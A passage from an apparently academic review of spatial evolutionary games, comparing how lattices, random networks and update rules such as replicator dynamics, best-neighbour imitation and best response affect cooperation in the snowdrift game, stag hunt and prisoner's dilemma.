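The contrast between compact clusters and thin branches is puzzling because an arbitrarily small change in S can turn one game into the other. Taylor and Day, in their commentary on the 2004 paper, place the change of geometry at the point where cost equals benefit and call it "perplexing". Roca and colleagues object that an explanation in which clusters suddenly stop being compact at S = 0 must be incomplete. The payoffs change continuously there, and full defection is the only stable outcome of the well-mixed game both at S = 0 and just below it.

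Roca and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons mixed up two differences, the game and the update rule. Nowak and May, whose games lie on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, used best-neighbour imitation, while Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule. When Roca and colleagues plotted both games under the same rule, the two curves depended on T in a similar way. With the replicator rule, cooperators did well in both games at low T and badly at high T. In the snowdrift game, the change from gain to loss came at T ≈ 1.15 with the replicator rule and at T ≈ 1.7 with best-neighbour imitation. The large difference between Nowak and May's result and Hauert and Doebeli's therefore comes mostly from the update rule.

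This settles the apparent contradiction between the two famous papers, but Roca and colleagues also deny that cluster dynamics differ between the games. Fu and colleagues' later simulations count against that claim, because cooperators still formed compact clusters in the prisoner's dilemma and branches in the snowdrift game when both games used the replicator rule.

The two findings are compatible when the games are placed on the T–S plane. The compact clusters that Fu and colleagues show near extinction come from a prisoner's dilemma with T ≈ 1.16 and S ≈ −0.16, and the scattered cooperators come from a snowdrift game with T = 1.7 and S = 0.3. These points are far apart, so the change from compact clusters to scattered cooperators could occur anywhere between them. A lone cooperator with eight neighbours persists if 8S ≥ T, and the line S = T/8 lies inside the snowdrift square, above the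 border with the prisoner's dilemma at S = 0. In a snowdrift game with T = 1.2 and S = 0.1, for example, a lone cooperator earns 0.8 while each neighbour earns 1.2, so it disappears, just as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators therefore depend on clusters in snowdrift games close to the border too, and there need not be a qualitative change at S = 0.

Taylor and Day's version of the puzzle has a simpler solution. They turn the snowdrift game into the blizzard game by raising c above b. With k = 8, cooperators die out along that path at c = 7b/8, before the game changes at c = b, so no clusters are left to change shape. The blizzard games beyond that point have an even higher T and a negative S. The compact clusters in the prisoner's dilemma come from games on a different line of the plane, where b is still much larger than c and a cooperator's help goes only to the other player.

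### Individuals who cooperate with some probability

In all these simulations, an individual either always cooperates or always defects. Animals and people can also cooperate with some probability p, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. In a well-mixed population, allowing mixed strategies doesn't change the overall level of cooperation. A random opponent is equally likely to cooperate whether half the population always cooperates or everyone cooperates half the time.

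On a lattice the two cases can differ. EvoLudo includes a version of the model in which each individual has its own p, offspring inherit it with small random changes, and payoffs are averages over many encounters with each neighbour. For a snowdrift game in which a well-mixed population would cooperate 30% of the time, average cooperation settled at roughly 10% under synchronous updating but ended up above the well-mixed level under asynchronous updating. The example shown on the site has reached 20% and is still rising.

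Timing made little difference when individuals always cooperated or always defected, so the reversal with mixed strategies is a real limit on the 2004 finding. The cause of the reversal is uncertain because this version of the model also uses a different update rule. Small changes in p produce small payoff differences, and the original rule hardly responds to them, so Hauert replaced it with a rule based on the Fermi function, which also allows a neighbour who earns less to take over a site.

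The new rule may itself favour cooperators. A neighbour with the same payoff as the occupant has a one-in-two chance of success, and all eight neighbours compete, so if payoffs are nearly equal, the occupant keeps its site only about once in 256 updates. In almost every update, the neighbours therefore compete for the site as if it were vacant. This resembles death–birth updating, under which the losses in Hauert's snowdrift-type games for groups almost disappeared. It does not explain why synchronous updating with the same rule produces so little cooperation. Running the new rule with individuals who always cooperate or always defect would separate the effect of mixed strategies from that of the rule.

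The result also depends on how payoffs are calculated. If an individual's success depends on a single encounter instead of an average over many, the outcome is largely luck. According to EvoLudo, the resulting fluctuations destroy all spatial patterns, and the lattice gives the same result as a well-mixed population.

### Empty sites and movement

Hauert and Doebeli's lattice is also completely full, and nobody moves. In 2009, Estrella Sicardi, Hugo Fort and colleagues left some sites empty and let individuals move into them at random. They found that this could remove the loss of cooperation in the snowdrift game, and that it raised cooperation further in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

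Both changes weaken the competition between neighbours that accounts for much of the loss. An individual that moves away, for example, no longer competes with the neighbours it has just helped or exploited. But movement also brings the population closer to being well mixed. If individuals moved very often between updates, the share of cooperators would return to 1 − ρ. A return to this baseline may therefore mean only that movement has undone the spatial structure. Space helps cooperators in the snowdrift game only if their share rises above 1 − ρ, as it does on a full lattice without movement when ρ is small enough.

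## The stag hunt on a lattice

A lone cooperator can survive among defectors in the snowdrift game, but in the stag hunt its payoff, S, is negative, and cooperation is worthwhile only alongside other cooperators. A well-mixed population that starts below the threshold share of cooperators therefore ends in full defection, although everyone would earn more under full cooperation. On a lattice, the share of cooperators varies from place to place, so a group can be above the threshold while the population as a whole is below it. If such a group grows, cooperation can spread to the whole lattice.

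### One run from start to finish

Roca and colleagues show this in a game with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, on a lattice of 10,000 individuals with k = 8. Half of the individuals, placed at random, cooperate at the start, and everyone follows the replicator rule. The lattice population ends in full cooperation, whereas a well-mixed population with the same start would end in full defection, because half is below the threshold of 0.65.

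The payoffs explain the course of the run. An individual with m cooperating neighbours earns 1.65m − 5.2 if it cooperates and 0.65m if it defects.

| Cooperating neighbours | Share of sites at the start | Payoff of a cooperator | Payoff of a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 36% | −0.25 or less | 0 to 1.95 |
| 4 | 27% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 22% | 3.05 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 11% | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 3% | 6.35 | 4.55 |
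| 8 | 0.4% | 8 | 5.2 |

Cooperation declines at first because cooperators earn 1.4 on average and defectors earn 2.6. A cooperator with three or fewer cooperating neighbours earns less than any defector on the lattice. Cooperators with few cooperating neighbours disappear, and one with a single cooperating neighbour has a roughly 40% chance of switching to defection in the first step alone.

Dense patches of cooperators survive the decline. A cooperator with seven cooperating neighbours earns 6.35, more than any defector can, so it never switches while those neighbours keep cooperating. The surviving patches grow into compact clusters, which spread until no defectors remain.

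Clusters of cooperators grow at their edges. On a straight edge, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 3.05, while the defector facing it has three and earns 1.95, so the defector may copy the cooperator but never the reverse. Growth is slow because each such defector has only about a 3% chance of switching per step. Under best-neighbour imitation, all of them would switch at once, and Roca and colleagues found that the same game then reached full cooperation much faster, even when only one third of the players started as cooperators.

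### Why triangles matter

Roca and colleagues attribute the growth of clusters to triangles, sets of three individuals who are all neighbours of each other. A defector that copies a cooperator at the edge of a cluster usually has several other cooperators from the cluster as neighbours. These neighbours help it earn enough to keep cooperating and to be copied by others.

This overstates how well the new cooperator does. On a straight edge with k = 8, three of its eight neighbours cooperate, a local share of 0.375, far below the threshold of 0.65. It earns −0.25, less than every defector next to it. Nobody copies it, and it may soon switch back.

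Triangles help mainly through the cooperators behind a new cooperator. With k = 8, the new cooperator raises the payoff of three cooperators on the old edge from 3.05 to 4.7. Two of these three are also neighbours of the next defector along the edge, which gives that defector a stronger incentive to switch. With k = 4, the new cooperator helps only the one cooperator directly behind it, which has no other defector as a neighbour. The cooperators that the next defector along the edge can copy therefore earn no more than before, while the defector's own payoff has risen.

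The replicator rule gives the size of this effect for the same game on all three lattices. Suppose one defector on a straight edge has just switched:

| | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering coefficient | 0 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Cooperating neighbours of the new cooperator | 1 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| Chance that it switches back in the next step | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Expected number of the two defectors beside it that join it in the next step | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

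With k = 4, the new cooperator is almost three times as likely to switch back as to be joined by another cooperator beside it. With k = 8, the two outcomes are about equally likely. These numbers do not predict where cooperation wins, because real edges are irregular and clusters have corners, but they show how much harder it is for an edge to advance on a lattice without triangles.

### Lattices and random networks

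Roca and colleagues ran the same games on random networks with the same k as the lattices. Under the replicator rule, both structures raised cooperation in the stag hunt. At k = 4, the effect was slightly stronger on the lattice. As k increased, the effect of the random network faded, as one would expect when each individual samples more of the population, while the effect of the lattice became much stronger. The gap between them was large at k = 6 and k = 8.

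Under best-neighbour imitation, random networks clearly raised cooperation at every k, so part of the gain under that rule does not come from geometry. Lattices with k = 6 and k = 8 still raised it much more, to close to full cooperation across the stag hunt square.

Roca and colleagues also redirected about 1% of the links in their lattices to random places, which creates shortcuts across the population but leaves most triangles intact. The final shares of cooperators hardly changed, although populations reached them sooner. Long distances between individuals are therefore not what helps cooperators, which supports the explanation based on triangles.

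For cooperation to spread, triangles have to overlap in a chain that runs through the whole population, as they do on lattices with k = 6 and k = 8. In their review, Roca and colleagues describe networks made of small groups in which everyone is linked to everyone, with only a few links between groups. These networks contain many triangles, but games on them turn out much as they do on the square lattice with k = 4, which has none.

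Research on less regular networks has found similar results. *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010) reports that in simulations of games of this kind on social networks, clustering, and especially tightly linked communities, helped populations reach the outcome that is best for everyone. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) reports that populations also reach it faster on clustered networks.

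The role of triangles may also settle an older disagreement about the prisoner's dilemma. Cohen and colleagues found that a lattice and a random network sustained cooperation equally well, but Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli concluded in *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* that clustering was decisive.

In the model that Ifti and colleagues used, individuals choose how much to invest in helping others. An investment of I lowers the investor's payoff by 0.7I and raises the other player's by 8(1 − e^(−I)). Individuals copy the investment of the neighbour with the highest payoff, with small random changes. On a square lattice with eight neighbours each, the average investment rose from almost nothing to about 1.05. It stayed near that level with 24 neighbours, fell to 0.85 with 48 and 0.6 with 80, and was close to zero with 120. Cooperation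 lasted up to an average of about 150 links per individual on strongly clustered networks, but only up to about 20 on random ones.

Roca and colleagues attribute the difference to Cohen's lattice, which had k = 4 and therefore no triangles. Cohen and colleagues had warned against concluding that clustering never helps, and had mentioned other experiments in which it had a small positive effect.

This explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in more than the number of triangles. Cohen's agents, unlike Ifti's, could retaliate against defectors. Ifti's clustered networks also gave some individuals many more links than others, and the review by Roca and colleagues shows that unequal numbers of links can change the level of cooperation even without clustering. Repeating Cohen's experiment with k = 8 would test the explanation more directly. The evidence for the stag hunt is easier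 to interpret because Roca and colleagues changed only the network.

### How much the starting share matters

In a well-mixed population, whether full cooperation wins depends on the starting share of cooperators. It wins in a quarter of the stag hunt square when that share is one third, in half of the square when it is one half, and in three quarters when it is two thirds.

Roca and colleagues tried these three starts on a lattice with k = 8. Under best-neighbour imitation, the boundary between full cooperation and full defection was the same for all three. Cooperation takes over where the straight-edge condition, T − S < 5/3, holds, which is 94% of the stag hunt square. There, a single 2 × 3 block of cooperators is enough to convert the whole lattice.

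How reliable this is depends on the size of the lattice. On 10,000 sites, a random start with one third cooperators contains about 27 such blocks on average. With 20% cooperators the average is about one, and with 10% it is about one in every fifty runs. A population that starts with very few cooperators can therefore still fail to reach cooperation under best-neighbour imitation, unless the lattice is larger or the payoffs allow smaller blocks to grow.

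Under the replicator rule, more games end in full cooperation when cooperators start as two thirds of the population than when they start as one third, as in a well-mixed population. But the lattice raised cooperation at all three starting shares.

Small clusters of cooperators are much less likely to grow under the replicator rule than under best-neighbour imitation. In the game with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, a 3 × 3 block of cooperators among defectors always grows under best-neighbour imitation, because its corners copy the cooperator in the middle, which earns 8. Under the replicator rule, each corner earns −0.25 and compares itself with one random neighbour, often a defector. In the first step, the block loses 0.32 cooperators on average and gains 0.17. Larger patches have a better chance, and a random start contains more of them when cooperators are common.

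Hauert had reached a different conclusion in his 2002 survey. He found that, under rules that involve chance, a lattice tends to make the outcome depend less on the starting share of cooperators. More games ended in cooperation than in a well-mixed population when cooperators started at 20%, but fewer did when they started at 80%. On his account, a lattice can hurt cooperation in the stag hunt if cooperators are common at the start.

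Roca and colleagues reject this finding and attribute it to Hauert's short runs. Their objection is a good one here, because his runs lasted 48 generations and a defector on a straight edge takes about 32 steps on average to make the first switch. Many lattices must still have been changing when he stopped. Populations moving slowly towards full cooperation or full defection would then have been counted as mixed, which would look like levelling out.

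But the two studies also covered different games. Roca and colleagues considered values of S down to −1 and T down to 0, while Hauert went down to −5 for both. His range includes the game with S = −3 and T = 0, where the threshold is 0.75, so a well-mixed population that starts with 80% cooperators ends in full cooperation. On a lattice with k = 8, a cooperator on a straight edge earns −4 and the defector facing it earns 0, so large patches of defectors can grow. A fifth of the cooperators also start with three or more defecting neighbours, enough to push their payoff below zero.

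Such losses can occur almost nowhere in the stag hunt square. In every game there that takes a well-mixed population from two thirds cooperators to full cooperation, T − S is below 1.5, and straight edges favour cooperators. The starts and payoffs used by Roca and colleagues were therefore unlikely to reveal the harm that Hauert reported. Longer runs over his wider range, starting from 80% cooperators, would show whether it is real.

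On lattices with k = 4 and 20% cooperators at the start, Hauert found that the outcome changed roughly at T = 2 + 2S. Below this value of T, a 2 × 2 block of cooperators grows at its corners under best-neighbour imitation. This condition holds in three quarters of the stag hunt square, whereas a well-mixed population with the same start reaches full cooperation in only an eighth of it.

Aydogmus (2026) gives a different boundary for the same rule, neighbourhood and starting share. In his analysis, patches of cooperators expand if 1 + S > T, the condition for cooperation to be risk-dominant, and shrink otherwise. This cannot be the boundary in general. With S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, defection is risk-dominant, but each member of a 2 × 2 block of cooperators earns 0.7 and each of the eight defectors bordering it earns 0.65, so all eight switch to cooperation. Aydogmus derived his boundary from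 a pattern of alternating stripes one site wide, and his simulations tested whether small disturbances spread, not which strategy won. Hauert's condition is the better guide to the final share of cooperators.

### Skyrms on local interaction

The philosopher Brian Skyrms brought the question to political philosophy. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) calls the game "a prototype of the social contract". Hunting hare represents the state of nature, in which nobody depends on anyone else, and the problem is how a population of hare hunters could come to hunt stag.

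Local interaction looked like a promising answer because Skyrms had found that it lets the custom of dividing a resource equally spread through a population stuck in a wasteful mixture of demands. In *Stag Hunt with Neighbors*, Skyrms (2012) asks whether it can also move a population from hunting hare to hunting stag. He begins with "the bad news" from a 1993 model by the economist Glenn Ellison, in which players choose best responses to their neighbours and the risk-dominant strategy, often hare hunting, spreads. Blume showed that updating players in random order is enough to produce the same outcome.

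Imitation can give the opposite result. In *The Dynamics of Norms and Convention under Local Interactions and Imitation*, Ille (2011) finds that, under certain conditions, players who copy the most successful member of their reference group are very likely to settle on the better but riskier convention.

Suppose half a stag is worth 5 and a hare 3, as before, and stag hunters meet hare hunters along a straight edge on a lattice with k = 8. A stag hunter on the edge has five neighbours who also hunt stag, so it earns 25. The hare hunter opposite earns 3 with each of its eight neighbours, for a total of 24. A hare hunter that copies its most successful neighbour will therefore switch to hunting stag.

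A player who switched to stag hunting alone would have only three stag-hunting neighbours and earn 15, so a player who worked out the best response would keep hunting hare. But under synchronous best-neighbour imitation, the others along the edge switch at the same time, so each gains two more stag-hunting neighbours and earns 25. Imitation helps a population leave the hare-hunting state because imitators judge stag hunting by the payoff of players who already hunt stag together.

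### How far the benefit extends

Roca and colleagues conclude that lattices help cooperation most robustly in the stag hunt. In their simulations of that game, lattices raised cooperation under best-neighbour imitation, the Moran rule, the replicator rule and a variant of the replicator rule in which all neighbours compete. In the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, the effect of a lattice depended much more on the update rule.

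The benefit was much weaker under the Moran rule and appeared mainly on lattices, with little effect on random networks. The example with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65 suggests why it was weaker. If payoffs had no influence, an individual on a straight edge would adopt the opposite strategy a third of the time, because three of the nine individuals in its pool use it. With payoffs, defectors switch 40% of the time and cooperators 25%. Cooperators still have the advantage, but so many individuals switch in both directions that a straight edge breaks up in a single step. Under the replicator rule, 3% of the defectors on the edge switch and none of the cooperators do.

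The robustness claim therefore applies to rules under which individuals copy others, and it is strongest when they rarely copy someone who earns less. It does not apply to best response, which favors the risk-dominant strategy.

Later lattice studies have mostly changed the game as well as the structure. In *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, Chen, Zhang and Li (2026) let payoffs depend on the current share of cooperators, and report that simulations on a lattice agree with their equations for a well-mixed population. This is little evidence on whether a lattice helps in an ordinary stag hunt. In the part of their model named after the stag hunt, full defection is unstable even without a lattice, because the payoffs of cooperators and defectors swap when nobody cooperates. A few cooperators can then always spread, so the population doesn't need a lattice to escape mutual defection.

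*Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* (2023) bears more directly on the importance of the stag hunt. In its model, each site on a square lattice has its own game, and the games evolve along with the strategies. When the games started in random positions, stag hunts and harmony games came to occupy most of the lattice, and a few prisoner's dilemmas remained. When sites with the same game started next to each other, the prisoner's dilemmas vanished and stag hunts became even more common. Cooperation was also generally higher on the lattice than on structures without spatial correlations. If payoffs in nature can evolve in a similar way, populations on a lattice may tend to end up playing the stag hunt, the game in which a lattice helps most.

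## Imitation and best response: how the update rule changes the answer

In the stag hunt, a lattice helps cooperators under all the copying rules that Roca and colleagues tried. In the snowdrift game, whether it helps or hurts them depends on the rule. Killingback and Doebeli found in 1996 that a lattice often leaves more cooperators than a well-mixed population, but Hauert and Doebeli found in 2004 that it often leaves fewer. In 2005, Sysi-Aho and colleagues found fewer cooperators when cooperating takes little effort relative to its benefit, and more when it takes a lot.

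### Three results for one game

Killingback and Doebeli studied the snowdrift game in its hawk–dove form. Their model was close to Nowak and May's, with all individuals updating at once and each copying its highest-scoring neighbour. Hawks were often rarer than in a well-mixed population, so doves, the cooperators, were more common.

The payoffs at straight edges and corners explain this gain. In the b-and-c snowdrift games T − S = 2ρ, so with k = 8 a straight edge of cooperators advances if 2ρ < 5/3, or ρ < 0.83. A square block of defectors grows at its corners only if T > 8/5, or ρ > 0.6. Cooperators therefore have a clear advantage up to ρ = 0.6, and both sides can grow between 0.6 and 0.83. Roca and colleagues found that under this rule the gain turns into a loss within that range, at T ≈ 1.7, or ρ ≈ 0.7.

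When Hauert and Doebeli replaced best-neighbour imitation with probabilistic copying of neighbours who earn more, cooperators did better than the baseline only at low ρ. This conflicts with the 1996 study, which Doebeli also worked on, but Doebeli and Hauert do not discuss the conflict when they cover spatial snowdrift games in their 2005 review. They credit the 1996 study with a different result, that a lattice helps Retaliator spread, a strategy that starts peacefully but fights back when attacked.

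In the third experiment, described in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, Sysi-Aho and colleagues placed cooperators and defectors at random on a 100 × 100 lattice, with k = 4 or k = 8 neighbours per player. Players took turns in random order. A player that would have earned more with the other strategy, given its neighbours' current choices, switched with probability p. After 500 rounds, the researchers averaged the share of cooperators over another 500. Changing p affected only how quickly the population settled, and starting with unequal shares of cooperators and defectors made little difference.

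With k = 8, the share of cooperators settled near 0.7 at ρ = 0.2 and near 0.3 at ρ = 0.8, compared with well-mixed baselines of 0.8 and 0.2. Cooperators survived at every cost ratio, whereas under the replicator rule they die out once the ratio reaches about 0.78.

In their study of best response, Roca and colleagues reran this experiment and Hauert and Doebeli's with k = 8 and the same random starts. They reproduced both curves exactly, so the results differ because of the update rule, not a programming error.

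### Best response in the snowdrift game

With k = 8, a best-response player cooperates when fewer than 8(1 − ρ) of its neighbours do. At ρ = 0.2 this limit is 6.4, so the player cooperates if up to six neighbours cooperate and defects if seven or eight do. The same rule applies for any ρ between 1/8 and 1/4. As ρ rises, the final share of cooperators therefore changes only at multiples of 1/8, or of 1/4 when k = 4, whereas the baseline 1 − ρ falls smoothly.

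When the cost is very low (ρ < 1/9), a counting argument shows that the lattice must reduce cooperation. If ρ is below 1/8, a player defects only when all eight neighbours cooperate. Once no player wants to switch, no two defectors can be neighbours, so each 2 × 2 square contains at most one. Every cooperator must also have at least one defecting neighbour, or it would defect itself. Each defector has only eight neighbours, so at least one site in nine must hold a defector. The share of cooperators therefore lies between 3/4 and 8/9, which is below the baseline whenever ρ < 1/9.

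At high cost, the same argument works with the strategies swapped. For ρ above 7/8, cooperators make up between 1/9 and 1/4 of the population, so the lattice must raise cooperation when ρ is above 8/9.

This symmetry holds for the whole curve. A player cooperates when fewer than 8(1 − ρ) neighbours cooperate, so it defects when fewer than 8ρ neighbours defect. Swapping the names of the strategies turns a game with ratio ρ into one with ratio 1 − ρ. If both strategies start in equal numbers, a loss of 0.1 at ρ = 0.2 implies a gain of 0.1 at ρ = 0.8.

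The snowdrift square as a whole has the same symmetry, because exchanging S with T − 1 has the same effect as exchanging the strategies. Under best response, if both strategies start out equally common, average cooperation over the square must therefore be 0.5 on any network. Roca and colleagues found that this average matches the well-mixed value, but it would match whether or not the lattice matters. The same is true of their average for the stag hunt square.

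Under best response, a lattice can also raise cooperation without positive assortment. When nobody wants to switch, at most a share 1 − ρ of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, and at least that share of a defector's neighbours do. Assortment is therefore never positive, yet at high cost the lattice has more cooperators than a well-mixed population. The assortment formula fails here because it assumes that the population settles when cooperators and defectors earn the same.

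At ρ = 0.8, for example, each cooperator has at most one cooperating neighbour and earns between 0.2 and 0.3 per encounter. When 30% of players cooperate, defectors average about 0.7. A cooperator that copied successful neighbours would soon defect. Under best response it keeps cooperating, because with so few cooperating neighbours it would earn at most 0.225 by defecting.

The average payoff in this arrangement is at least as high as in a well-mixed population. At ρ = 0.8, it is between 0.56 and 0.60 per encounter, compared with 0.36 in a well-mixed population. At ρ = 0.2, the lattice lowers the share of cooperators from 0.8 to 0.7, but the average payoff is still at least the well-mixed 0.96, because hardly any defectors are next to each other.

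A cluster of cooperators fares very differently under the three rules. At ρ = 0.5 and k = 8, a cooperator on a straight edge earns 6.5 and the defector opposite earns 4.5. The whole edge advances under best-neighbour imitation, while under the replicator rule cooperators advance one at a time and the edge becomes ragged. Under best response, the edge breaks up because the cooperator would earn 7.5 by defecting and the defector would earn 5.5 by cooperating. Cooperators inside the cluster would also earn more by defecting.

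Roca, Sánchez and Cuesta (2012), in *Individual strategy update and emergence of cooperation in social networks*, give a general reason why a lattice matters little under best response. Players can adopt a strategy that none of their neighbours use, so clusters are unstable from the start. This reasoning is right for the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma but wrong for the stag hunt, where a player surrounded by cooperators does best to cooperate, so clusters can change only at their edges.

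The same paper reports a slight gain for cooperators under best response in the prisoner's dilemma at low r. This gain is impossible for r > 0, because defecting is then the best response to any set of neighbours. At r = 0 the two strategies have the same payoff, so cooperators have no reason to switch.

### Copying rules and random networks

In *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks* (2006), Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini tried to resolve the conflict by directly comparing the replicator rule, a version of the Moran rule and best-neighbour imitation. They simulated 2,500 players on a 50 × 50 lattice with k = 8, on three copies of it with 1%, 5% or 10% of the links moved to random places, and on a fully random network. They ran each combination 50 times for 5,000 steps, with synchronous and asynchronous updating.

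The lattice lowered cooperation over most of the range under the replicator rule, as Hauert and Doebeli had found, but raised it under synchronous best-neighbour imitation, as Killingback and Doebeli had found. Under the Moran rule, the lattice raised cooperation at low and medium ρ and lowered it at high ρ. Results were similar on networks with a few moved links, which keep most of the lattice's triangles.

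Under the replicator rule, cooperation was below the baseline on the random network as well as on the lattice, so some of the loss comes from having a few fixed partners. But a small share of cooperators survived on the random network at costs where they died out on the lattice, which suggests that the lattice's structure adds to the loss.

Tomassini and colleagues explain this difference with a pair of neighbouring cooperators among defectors. Each member earns 8 − 7ρ, a defector that touches one of them 1 + ρ, and a defector that touches both 2 + 2ρ. On a large random network, almost no defector touches both, so the pair earns more than its neighbours up to ρ = 7/8. On the lattice, a pair has three shared neighbours on average, and each member has four other defecting neighbours. Each of those four may copy the cooperator, while the cooperator may copy one of the three shared neighbours.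 With the replicator rule, the two flows balance when

4(7 − 8ρ) = 3(9ρ − 6), which gives ρ = 46/59 ≈ 0.78.

Above this value, a pair is more likely to lose a member than to gain one. Lone cooperators also disappear from about 0.78 upwards, so neither pairs nor lone cooperators can sustain cooperation. Triangles give some defectors two cooperators to exploit, so they help eliminate cooperators in a snowdrift game with a high cost of cooperation, even though they help cooperators spread in the stag hunt.

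The results for the Moran rule need more caution. That rule requires positive payoffs, so Tomassini and colleagues added a constant to all of them, which made the highest possible payoff only twice the lowest. Adding a constant weakens selection under the Moran rule, so the intensity of selection changed along with the update rule.

Asynchronous updating gave more cooperation under this rule. Tomassini and colleagues suggest this is because when a neighbour copies a cooperator, both do better by cooperating with each other, whereas a defector that is copied loses someone to exploit. Under synchronous updating, the cooperator may switch to defection in the same step, so the neighbour that copied it gets no help from it.

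### A straight edge in the stag hunt

In some stag hunts, cooperators win under imitation but lose under best response. With S = −0.65 and T = 0.65 on a lattice with k = 8, a straight edge of cooperators advances under imitation because the cooperators on it earn 3.05 and the defectors facing them earn only 1.95.

A best-response player ignores what its neighbours earn. The edge cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 3.05, but it would earn 5 × 0.65 = 3.25 by defecting, so it switches and cooperation retreats. The edge defector has three cooperating neighbours and keeps defecting, because cooperating would earn it −0.25.

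In any stag hunt, a best-response player cooperates if the share of cooperators among its neighbours exceeds the game's threshold. On a straight edge between cooperators and defectors with k = 8, this share is 3/8 for defectors and 5/8 for cooperators. Cooperators therefore advance if the threshold is below 3/8 and retreat if it is above 5/8, while the edge stays still in between. In the example, the threshold is 0.65, slightly above 5/8, so cooperators retreat. Under best response, cooperators advance along straight edges in 30% of the stag hunt square, compared with 94% under best-neighbour imitation.

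Edges are rarely perfectly straight. Where part of an edge is one column further forward than the rest, the players at the step have as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones, which is equivalent to facing an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. The risk-dominant strategy is by definition the best response to such an opponent, so the step moves in its favour.

| Edge | Cooperating neighbours of the defector | Cooperating neighbours of the cooperator | Cooperation advances if the threshold is below | Cooperation retreats if the threshold is above |
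|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 8, straight or diagonal | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| k = 8, at a step | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| k = 4, straight | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| k = 4, diagonal or at a step | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Roca and colleagues observed this process in a game with S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.43 and cooperation is risk-dominant. They used k = 8 and started with one third cooperators, a start from which a well-mixed population would end in full defection. About a quarter of sites in such a start have at least four cooperating neighbours. On the lattice, isolated cooperators disappeared, but denser clusters survived and grew wherever an edge had a step. In the run shown, they took over the lattice.

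In other runs, growth stopped. With k = 8, a cluster with only straight and diagonal sides and no notches cannot grow at this threshold unless it meets another cluster, because every defector around it has at most three cooperating neighbours. With k = 4, diagonal edges keep moving, so only rectangular clusters can stop growing. Roca and colleagues never found a mixed final population on that lattice.

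### The role of the starting share

Roca and colleagues tested best response on many kinds of network, including random networks and scale-free ones, in which a few individuals have many links. When half the players cooperated at the start, the results were almost the same on all of them. They concluded that the type of network makes little difference under best response, and suggested that networks may matter less to real economic behaviour than studies of imitation imply.

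In the stag hunt, however, starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors can hide an effect of the lattice. From that start, cooperation wins in a well-mixed population if the threshold is below one half. Steps move forward on a lattice under the same condition, so the two populations reach the same outcome for different reasons.

Other initial shares of cooperators give different results on a lattice and in a well-mixed population. With one third cooperators, cooperation wins in a quarter of the stag hunt square in a well-mixed population and in about half of it on lattices with k = 4 and k = 6. With two thirds, this region shrinks from three quarters of the square in a well-mixed population to about half on a lattice. Under best response, a lattice therefore helps cooperators who start as a minority and harms those who start as a majority. Hauert's 2002 survey reported this kind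 of effect for copying rules that involve chance, but Roca and colleagues did not find it for those rules.

Random networks had a smaller effect in the same direction, which Roca and colleagues could not clearly explain. The small number of neighbours may be enough to produce this effect. With k = 8 and a threshold of 0.35, a player needs three cooperating neighbours to prefer cooperation. If a third of the population cooperates at random, 53% of players have at least three, so cooperation grows even though its share is below the threshold. If the threshold is between 3/8 and 1/2, a player needs four, and only 26% have that many. By this estimate, cooperation wins in 30% of the stag hunt square instead of 25%.

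### Ellison, Blume and imitation on a ring

A ring where everyone has two neighbours illustrates why the risk-dominant strategy spreads in Ellison's and Blume's economic models of best response. Any player on a border between two strategies has one neighbour of each kind. The risk-dominant strategy is the best response to that even split, so the border always moves in its favour.

In the stag hunt where half a stag is worth 5 and a hare 3, hunting hare is risk-dominant. A stag hunter at the end of a group earns 5 from its two encounters but would earn 6 by hunting hare, so under best response it switches. The group shrinks from both ends until no stag hunters remain.

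With best-neighbour imitation, the same group survives. The stag hunter at its end has a hare-hunting neighbour who earns 6, but also a stag-hunting neighbour inside the group who earns 10, so it keeps hunting stag. The hare hunter across the border earns more than the stag hunter it could copy, so it doesn't switch either. Imitation therefore preserves stag hunting, the better outcome, on a ring but doesn't spread it, whereas on a lattice with k = 8 it does both, because a stag hunter on a straight edge has more stag-hunting neighbours than one at the end of a group on a ring.

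Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked showed that imitation can also sustain altruism, which best response never can. In their 1998 model, as summarised by Roca and colleagues, players on a ring play a prisoner's dilemma and imitate successful neighbours. Altruists survive if they live in groups, because most of their help then goes to other altruists. A high cost of cooperation can even lead to a large share of altruists, because only large groups survive it.

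Under best-neighbour imitation, an altruist at the end of a long group copies whichever neighbour earns more. The altruist itself earns b − 2c, the defector beside it earns b, and the altruist on its other side, which has two altruist neighbours, earns 2b − 2c. The altruist at the end therefore keeps cooperating if 2b − 2c > b, or b > 2c, even though it would earn more by defecting.

### Mixing two copying rules

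Best-neighbour imitation requires every player to identify the highest earner nearby without error. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, tested whether the benefits of best-neighbour imitation fade when players sometimes follow a less demanding rule. At each update, each player used the replicator rule with a fixed probability and best-neighbour imitation otherwise.

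In a prisoner's dilemma with S = −0.7 and T = 1.1 on a lattice with k = 8, each rule alone led to full defection. Over a wide range of mixtures, almost everyone cooperated. On a straight edge, cooperators earn 2.9 and defectors 3.3, so under best-neighbour imitation alone the edge stands still. The replicator rule creates irregularities that allow it to advance:

1. A cooperator on the edge uses the replicator rule and copies a defector, which leaves a hole in the edge.
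2. The defectors opposite the hole lose a cooperating neighbour and now earn 2.2. One of them uses the replicator rule and copies a cooperator further along, which still earns 2.9.
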